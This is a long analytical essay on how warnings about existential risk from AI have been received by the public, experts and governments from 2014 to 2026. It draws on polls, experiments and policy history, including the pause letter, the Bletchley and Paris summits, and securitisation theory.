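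"Loss of control" is another phrase that can mislead. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, quotes President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "forestall loss of control". Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* considered this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI, but doubted that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before, used "human control" in a wider sense that included preserving people's own judgement and power.

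### One word in three legal systems

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a computer to compare what "safety" means in policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each collection and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then measured the link between two terms *x* and *y* with a standard formula, normalised pointwise mutual information:

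NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

"Safety" was most strongly linked to "health" in the European texts (0.52) and to "robustness" in the American texts (0.38), while *anquan* in the Chinese texts was most strongly linked to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe regulates AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system that has to work reliably, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They argue that the three are governing different things, which would make agreement difficult even if all of them wanted it.

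The European result is the best supported. Each use of a word falls into 15 overlapping windows of text, so the 975 windows containing "health" imply at least 65 uses. "Stability" was in 135 windows, or about nine uses. "Robustness" was in only 15, and 14 of those also contained "safety", so the main American result may depend on a single sentence. The conclusion about the United States is plausible for other reasons, but this count adds little support.

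Guo and Zhang also overstate their results when they say they undermine explanations based on rivalry, because two governments can define "safety" differently and still compete for the same chips and engineers.

Grouping risks into categories can hide the difference between threats to a nation and threats to humanity. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares the risks named in American and Chinese documents. Its category of "dangerous capabilities" covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that copies itself, and the paper describes all of these as relevant to national security. A warning about terrorists would therefore count as the same risk as one about AI beyond anyone's control.

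### From a text to its audience

A text can show that someone made a securitising move, but not that others accepted it. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The recommendation shows only that the commissioners wanted this extraordinary measure.

Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have already securitised AI, and ask why their rules differ. The paper's results give reason to doubt that assumption, because they include product certificates and reliability tests, which are common in industries where nobody claims that survival is at stake.

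Biden's executive order is a partial exception, because it is an official measure as well as a text. It required companies to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models, so Biden had clearly accepted that the government should act. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug and aircraft makers routinely face similar requirements. The order is therefore poor evidence that he saw AI as a threat to survival.

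Ted Lieu, a member of the House of Representatives, signed the extinction statement, so at least one legislator accepted its claim about the danger. The statement proposed no law, so his signature does not show how he would have voted on one.

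## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to AI warnings

Researchers can ask people directly whether they accept a warning about AI, but acceptance can mean several things. People may believe that AI could destroy humanity, rank that danger above other problems, or support a costly measure against it. Someone can believe in the danger without giving it priority or supporting such a measure.

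Most of the polls below are American. Many date from September and October 2026, just after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and President Trump rejected the idea.

### How many people believe the warning

The share of Americans who believe AI threatens humanity depends heavily on the question asked. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Another 15 percent saw a very small risk, 7 percent saw none and 15 percent were unsure, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*.

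Two other polls that autumn covered human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans how risky they thought the growth of AI was. The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Where the result appears | What respondents said | Share |
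|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | They were concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Blaze Media | There was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
| Blaze Media | The risk was significant, or destruction was almost certain | 37% |
| The Pulse of NH | There was a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone could be concerned, call the risk moderate, and deny that it is high, so all four results could describe the same public. In an August 2023 YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), about three-quarters of Democrats and Republicans thought AI could "someday" threaten the human race. That result can't be used to show a trend, because people agree much more readily that something could happen someday than that the risk is high.

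Questions about the pace of AI make a better comparison, because pollsters have asked them in similar words. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the polling centre NORC, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The September warnings had little visible effect on this measure, though 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news about them. Perhaps most people who could be persuaded already agreed.

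On another Reuters/Ipsos question, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September sample had 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

The gap between the parties may have changed more than the average did. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June (YouGov 2026), 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the Associated Press found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Republicans may have followed the president's lead. But the polls came from different firms, and interviews with the same people before and after September would be much better evidence.

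### Fearing a danger without putting it first

In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, far fewer Americans saw a high risk of extinction (33 percent) than saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent).

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Around 60 percent were worried about losing control of AI, but respondents ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

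In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues noticed the same thing about nuclear war. Many Americans thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few named it as one of the country's biggest problems. Schuman and colleagues gave two main reasons. People thought of nuclear war as something in the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were already happening. They also felt they could do nothing about it.

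The psychologist Susan Fiske described a similar gap in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*. Most people believed nuclear war would be horrific but showed little emotion and took little action. She linked antinuclear activism to thinking about the issue more often and to a sense of political efficacy, the belief that one's own political action can make a difference.

Feeling powerless probably matters for AI too. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In a Pew survey covered by the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI. About four in ten told the Associated Press that they trusted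 neither party on AI.

People placed nuclear war in the distant future, but it is less clear that they do the same with the danger from AI. None of the autumn results above shows when respondents expected that danger. If most expected it within five years, Schuman's first explanation would not apply, and powerlessness would have to explain more of the gap.

### What people say they would support

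Support for action falls as the action gets more drastic:

- 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies in the Quinnipiac poll.
- 55 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI down would be a good thing, and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing.
- 48 percent told Public First that developers should pause AI to reduce the risks, and 31 percent wanted them to continue.
- Few wanted to stop AI altogether in a mid-September poll of 2,051 people, published in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), though most wanted to slow it.

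None of these questions mentioned a downside for the respondent. A tougher question would be whether people would accept a three-year pause if it lowered the value of their pension or delayed new medicines. On Salter's questions about success, the polls show that many Americans like the remedy but leave open what they would give up for it.

Politicians mention rivalry with China more than any other drawback of acting on AI warnings. In an Associated Press poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them important. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73 percent prioritised safe and responsible development and 23 percent prioritised staying ahead of the rest of the world.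 CBS News found that most Americans wanted to slow AI and also to stay ahead of China. National securitisation (treating AI as a matter of national security) seems weaker among American voters than among their leaders, although many voters apparently want both safety and a lead over China.

### Experts

Technical experts disagree at least as much as voters do. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state, that the median AI researcher sees roughly a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all". He was citing surveys by a group called AI Impacts, but other people quote 5 percent from the same surveys.

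In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Expert estimates are evidently rough and depend on wording, as voters' answers do.

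*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the specialists, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 percent. If they had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, so even the top risk got only about twice that. A politician who asked these specialists what to do first would hear many different answers.

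*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain power and avoid being switched off. Many experts therefore supported the general warning without knowing one of the main arguments for it. Others disagreed with the emphasis on catastrophic risks, including one who was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

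*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 82 percent contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent of pairs about jobs. The contradictions came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, so values do not seem to be the main source of the disagreement. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

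Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. Still, the result suggests that evidence about how AI behaves is more likely to change experts' minds than arguments about the stakes, which they already accept.

Experts and voters also differ. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered voters on 18 possible harms. The voters thought the harms more likely and more serious than the experts did, and wanted slower AI development. These voters were already more worried than the experts, although advocates often assume that the public will follow once the experts agree.

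### Legislators and officials

There is much less evidence about legislators and officials. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff published a field experiment in 2023 in which more than 7,000 American state legislators received emails about AI policy. Emails that told a story and emails that gave expert information drew similar levels of interest. But interest, measured by actions such as clicking on a link, does not show that a legislator accepts that AI threatens human survival.

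A survey of officials would need to separate what they believe from what they think their superiors will tolerate. A defence ministry official may privately expect a catastrophe and still write memos about beating China. Public statements usually cannot reveal this, but anonymous interviews could if the official trusts the interviewer.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

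Three experiments each divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about the existential risks of AI, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. In the first experiment, participants rated what AI was capable of. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much impact those outcomes would have. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

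The table compares people who read about extinction with those who read nothing. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
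| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The change of 0.28 was modest, at 7 percent of the scale's range, but people saw only five headlines.

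Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Only the second experiment included British participants, who may have reacted differently, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

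Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal impact ratings are strange if participants took extinction literally, since nothing could have a larger impact. Some may have read the statements as describing a bad but survivable crisis.

The experiments concern what individuals think, but attention can be scarcer in an institution. A newspaper with one technology reporter, or a foundation with a fixed budget, may have to choose between the two dangers even if its readers or donors worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise says the result does not settle how extinction warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

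### Which messages people choose

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they saw every message about three times.

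Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk got the lowest score overall, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms that people already recognise.

Their method shows which messages people prefer, but not how much any message changes their views. The test had no comparison group that read no message, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower a theme's average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical as well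 as an academic interest in the results.

They explain the poor score partly by saying that people avoid reminders of death, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a strong version of that explanation, because people who read about extinction took the danger somewhat more seriously instead of dismissing it.

Popular messages may also lead to measures that do nothing to prevent extinction. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely connected this worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A government that responds to fear about jobs could pay for training courses. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over narrower harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also help against larger ones, but they accept that it could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

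### Messengers and repeated warnings

AI company leaders are unusual messengers because they profit from the technology they warn about. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of the respondents in Politico's September poll thought these leaders sincerely believed AI could destroy humanity, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing. Sincerity alone doesn't give these leaders authority, since a listener may think a chief executive is sincere but mistaken.

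An experiment could measure the effect of the messenger directly. Baele and Thomson (2017), in *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, argue that experiments would help explain when securitising moves succeed or fail. Baele and Jalea (2023), in *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, reviewed 171 articles on securitisation in leading journals and found only three that used quantitative methods.

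Suppose an experiment randomly assigns 4,500 people to read one of nine versions of a warning about AI. The warning comes from a company head, an independent scientist or a general, and it describes a threat to humanity, the nation or children. Each version has about 500 readers, so each speaker has about 1,500. If the general persuades more people than the scientist, the difference can be attributed to the speaker, because everything else is the same on average. Such an experiment also avoids the problem Ruzicka found in case studies, since the researcher records the versions that fail as well as those that work.

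Evidence on repeated warnings about AI is mostly indirect. In late 1983, Americans heard about nuclear winter and watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. In a University of Chicago MA thesis, Powell observes that nuclear war seems to have felt no more imminent to them afterwards, and wonders whether the public had reached a saturation point. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as a success in drawing attention to the issue. Both could be right, because a film can get people talking about nuclear war without making them think it is more imminent.

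Opinion about the pace of AI also barely moved after the warnings of September 2026. People may have heard too many warnings to respond to new ones, or they may have been worried already. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could remind some participants of earlier AI warnings that have not come true, then show all participants a new one. If the reminded participants believed the new warning less, repeated warnings would be reducing advocates' credibility.

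### When the deciding audience is a president

Answering a survey takes little effort, and a person who tells a pollster that AI development should pause may never think about it again. Persuasion can also wear off. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each participant only once, so their results do not show whether the headlines still had an effect a week later.

Even lasting agreement among voters may not change policy. Sears argued that the great powers decide what happens to warnings about threats to humanity, and in the United States much of that decision belongs to the president. Trump rejected an AI slowdown that more Americans favoured than opposed, and in October 2026, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. He has reason to care about this disapproval only if it would change some people's votes. Voters can consider human control of AI extremely important and still choose a candidate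 because of grocery prices.

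## AI warnings and official responses from 2014 to August 2026

In 2016, after several famous people had spent two years warning publicly that AI could destroy humanity, President Barack Obama set the warning aside. President Donald Trump later did the same, much less politely.

### Musk, Hawking and the Obama White House

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that its inventors were "summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) reported that he called for an international regulatory framework. Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* quotes a more tentative Musk, who was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some oversight. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking said full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because people evolve too slowly to keep up with a machine that redesigns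 itself. Neither man set a deadline or proposed an emergency measure, so an official who believed them would not have known what to do next.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer-run non-profit, published an open letter with a much milder message. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The text, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research and mentioned "potential pitfalls" without naming any. Nobody had much reason to refuse, and the signatories included Yann LeCun, who later became a leading sceptic of extinction warnings, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Four days after the letter appeared, Musk gave $10 million for the research, according to Stop Killer Robots.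 The signatories quickly got some of what they wanted, but they had not claimed that survival was at stake.

When the White House asked for public comments on AI in 2016, some replies were dismissive. Stephen Smith, writing for the main association of AI researchers, said nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". An analyst at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had inspired much of the worry, recommended four topics for technical research.

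In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council expected AI as capable as people to be decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it said, the government should address existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund some long-term research.

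Obama took a similar view in a *Wired* interview excerpted by the Future of Humanity Institute. He said he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, but to worry about hostile people breaking into computer systems. He joked that somebody would need to be close to the power cord if a machine did try something.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls this outcome "very promising" because officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended research. On Salter's scale of success, AI risk had entered political discussion, but the government had not accepted it as a threat. The officials' argument about policy holds only while the danger is far away. Someone who expects superintelligent AI in five years may want a halt, which privacy rules and research grants do not provide.

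### The pause letter

A far stronger request came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

This time campaigners named an audience, a measure and a date, but they were less clear about the threat. They listed propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation, so a reader could believe in some of these dangers without seeing why training had to stop.

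The laboratories continued developing AI. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was not ready to pause. Musk signed the letter but registered his own AI company the same month, which probably did not help persuade the others. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed.

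Some academics rejected the letter too. The organisers had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, as evidence. The researchers who wrote it said through the DAIR Institute (2023) that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* likewise accepts that misinformation, safety and effects on work are real problems, but not in the way the letter implied.

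Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) argued that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, since voters now often told pollsters they were worried about AI. Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, by then hoped that a summit in Britain would help in "slowing down" AI. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the institute's letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, but the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities and no new laws.

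It is hard to say how much of the public concern came from the letter. Millions of people had been using ChatGPT since the previous winter, and many of them could have become worried without reading the letter.

### What leaders accepted in 2023

The signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement asked only for AI risk to be a "global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the head of Google DeepMind, whose parent company had declined to pause two months earlier.

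Political leaders found this sentence much easier to repeat. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament on 13 September. Von der Leyen (2023) spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" and proposed an expert body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She also called the EU's planned AI Act "pro-innovation" and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers.

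Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence on 26 October, a week before he hosted the world's first summit on AI safety. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but said people did not need to lose sleep over this "right now". He promised an AI Safety Institute to test new models, on top of £100 million for a taskforce, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, which is the early half of the Collingridge dilemma.

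Four days later President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is an AI, had given the president more to worry about. The order's strictest rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Biden, however, used it to collect information, requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. As far as outsiders knew, no model had yet used that much computing. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that the threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

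Biden's order was the strongest American measure of the year, but it did not prevent anyone from training an AI model. All three leaders had accepted that AI could do enormous harm, and two had quoted a sentence about extinction, but none accepted a remedy that would slow the companies much.

### The Bletchley summit

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, but the declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

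The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records two practical results. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, would lead an international report on the science of AI risk. Several governments and companies agreed that governments should test new models before release. China was not part of the testing agreement. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the agreement in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* as a deal between Western governments and American technology companies.

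Participants also discussed stronger measures but put them off to later summits. These included presuming certain models dangerous until their makers proved them safe, and letting governments test models during training. Many participants thought the companies' voluntary promises would eventually need to be made legally binding.

Even at Bletchley, the delegates did not treat AI as an emergency. According to CSIS, they said current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and did not pose an existential risk. US Vice-President Kamala Harris questioned the meaning of "existential" in a speech in London. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

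Judged by Salter's questions, Bletchley brought wide discussion, partial acceptance of the threat and a modest remedy. It fits what Corry calls a risk better than what he calls a threat.

### The reversal of early 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Three days later he signed his own order, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July his administration released an action plan titled "Winning the Race".

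The next full summit took place in Paris that February. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had signed the pause letter, attended and was disappointed. He described the summit in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. France had changed the name from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit, and the organisers focused on innovation and investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Bengio's report was ready, but the organisers gave it a back room, and researchers who wanted to discuss security threats hired space in hotels. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

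JD Vance, Trump's vice-president, said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted to regulate AI heavily. *The Times* reported that the Americans had insisted on a closing statement with no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The United States still refused to sign, as did Britain, whose government said the text did not do enough on global governance or national security.

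### Why governments changed course

The change of president is enough to explain why the United States dropped Biden's AI order. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it, and Congress had never written its reporting rules into law, so Trump could revoke it on his own.

The American election explains much less about the Paris summit, because some of the European leaders already in office had changed what they talked about. Macron was president throughout, and his government had chosen the summit's new name before Americans voted in November 2024. Von der Leyen, who had read out the extinction statement in 2023, came to Paris to announce a €200 billion investment fund for European AI.

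Commercial interest is a better explanation for their behaviour. Hundreds of billions of dollars were going into data centres in the United States, and European leaders wanted a share of the industry. But companies also had strong commercial interests in 2023, when their leaders were signing warnings. Since then the sums had grown, and there was more to lose by looking hostile to investors. French officials' memos on why they renamed the summit would be better evidence than the timing of the investment.

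Perhaps the warnings also lost force because nothing terrible happened. The signatories of the pause letter had wanted no one to train systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies repeatedly did, and no catastrophe had occurred by the Paris summit. The signatories had never said that disaster would follow within two years, but busy ministers might not remember that. The absence of disaster can explain why concern faded, but not why it rose, since there had been no disaster in 2023 either. Governments in 2023 had been surprised by ChatGPT, and that kind of surprise fades with time. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that a major security incident involving AI could bring the concern back.

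Sears would have attributed the reversal to rivalry with China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model how close it was to the leading American companies, and this was well known in Paris. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so the release cannot have caused the revocation. The rivalry is also older than the reversal. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later both countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Rivalry probably made the reversal easier to defend, but something else must have changed between 2023 and 2025.

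Some critics said that distant dangers were crowding out present harms. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* covered an event held the day before Sunak's speech, where Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI complained of "a small basket of speculative risks". Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher, said the summit would leave out questions about monopoly and who benefits from AI. A trade union leader objected that the organisers had not invited workers.

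Martin made the most practical version of this argument. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single catastrophic attack through computer networks, which never came, and that they paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal vast amounts of data. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are not evidence against his argument, because they did not include officials.

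These critics may have weakened the warnings, but they did not get the policies they wanted. If they had caused the reversal, governments in Paris would probably have turned from extinction to bias, surveillance and workers' rights, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found that current harms were "notably muted" there as well.

Other critics believe the warnings are still too influential. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that such claims shape policy and draw attention away from existing harms. Their examples from Europe are sound. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement, and Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also suggest that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but this is hard to reconcile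 with what Vance said in Paris.

The election therefore explains most of the American change, and money probably explains most of the European one. Both changes were easy because leaders had committed themselves to so little in 2023. A leader who had only quoted a warning could simply stop quoting it. Sunak had declared a presumption in favour of innovation while warning about losing control.

### Warnings after Paris

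In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there was both strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry.

This demand was more drastic than the six-month pause in training proposed in the 2023 letter, because a prohibition could last for decades. The demand also put the burden of proof on developers, as some participants at Bletchley had suggested for particular models. But the signatories did not say who should impose the prohibition or by when.

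More than 134,000 people eventually signed, over four times as many as had signed the pause letter by the time it expired. No government had adopted the prohibition by August 2026, and the leading companies kept trying to build superintelligence. A large number of signatures seems to have very little influence on what happens next, perhaps because signing takes almost no effort and politicians know it.

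The main warnings of 2026 were more varied:

- In January Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, and asked for laws on transparency and tighter limits on selling chips to China.
- In March the Future of Life Institute and a broad coalition issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They warned that companies would replace people in more and more roles and concentrate power in institutions that answer to nobody.
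- In April the scientists at the London dialogue called for safeguards against attacks by people using AI.
- In July President Xi Jinping called on countries to "forestall loss of control".

Amodei warned of a danger to everyone but proposed a measure aimed at one rival state. The institute, which had organised the letters of 2015, 2023 and 2025, emphasised jobs, dignity and liberty. Xi had more power than any earlier speaker on this subject, although it is unclear what he meant by "loss of control". By the end of August 2026, none of these warnings had led a government to halt the development of more powerful AI.

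### Whether the warnings failed

Campaigners and their opponents both tend to describe this history as a series of refusals. The table applies the middle three of Salter's questions to the warnings that included a clear request or received a clear answer.

| Warning | Main request | Did those in power accept a threat to survival? | Did they accept the remedy? | Did anyone gain new powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
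| Musk and Hawking, 2014 | Some oversight, from Musk | No | No | No |
| Open letter, 2015 | More research | The signatories did not claim one | Yes, in part | The signatories did not ask for any |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training | Not the companies | No | None to stop training |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A "global priority" | Some leaders, in speeches | In part | Yes, to collect information in the United States until January 2025 |
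| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition | Not enough to act on it | No | No |

Campaigners have repeatedly failed to stop AI development. They asked for a halt in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025, and got neither. Requests for research and testing have been fairly successful. Sears's ten cases show a similar pattern, in which the great powers accepted remedies that required them to give up little.

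The pause letter also included demands for tracking large amounts of computing power, outside audits and public money for safety research. Within eight months, Biden and Sunak had taken similar steps. Biden had ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and Sunak had founded an institute to test models. Nobody has shown that either leader took these ideas from the letter, but Sunak's choice of words makes it fairly certain that the extinction statement influenced him.

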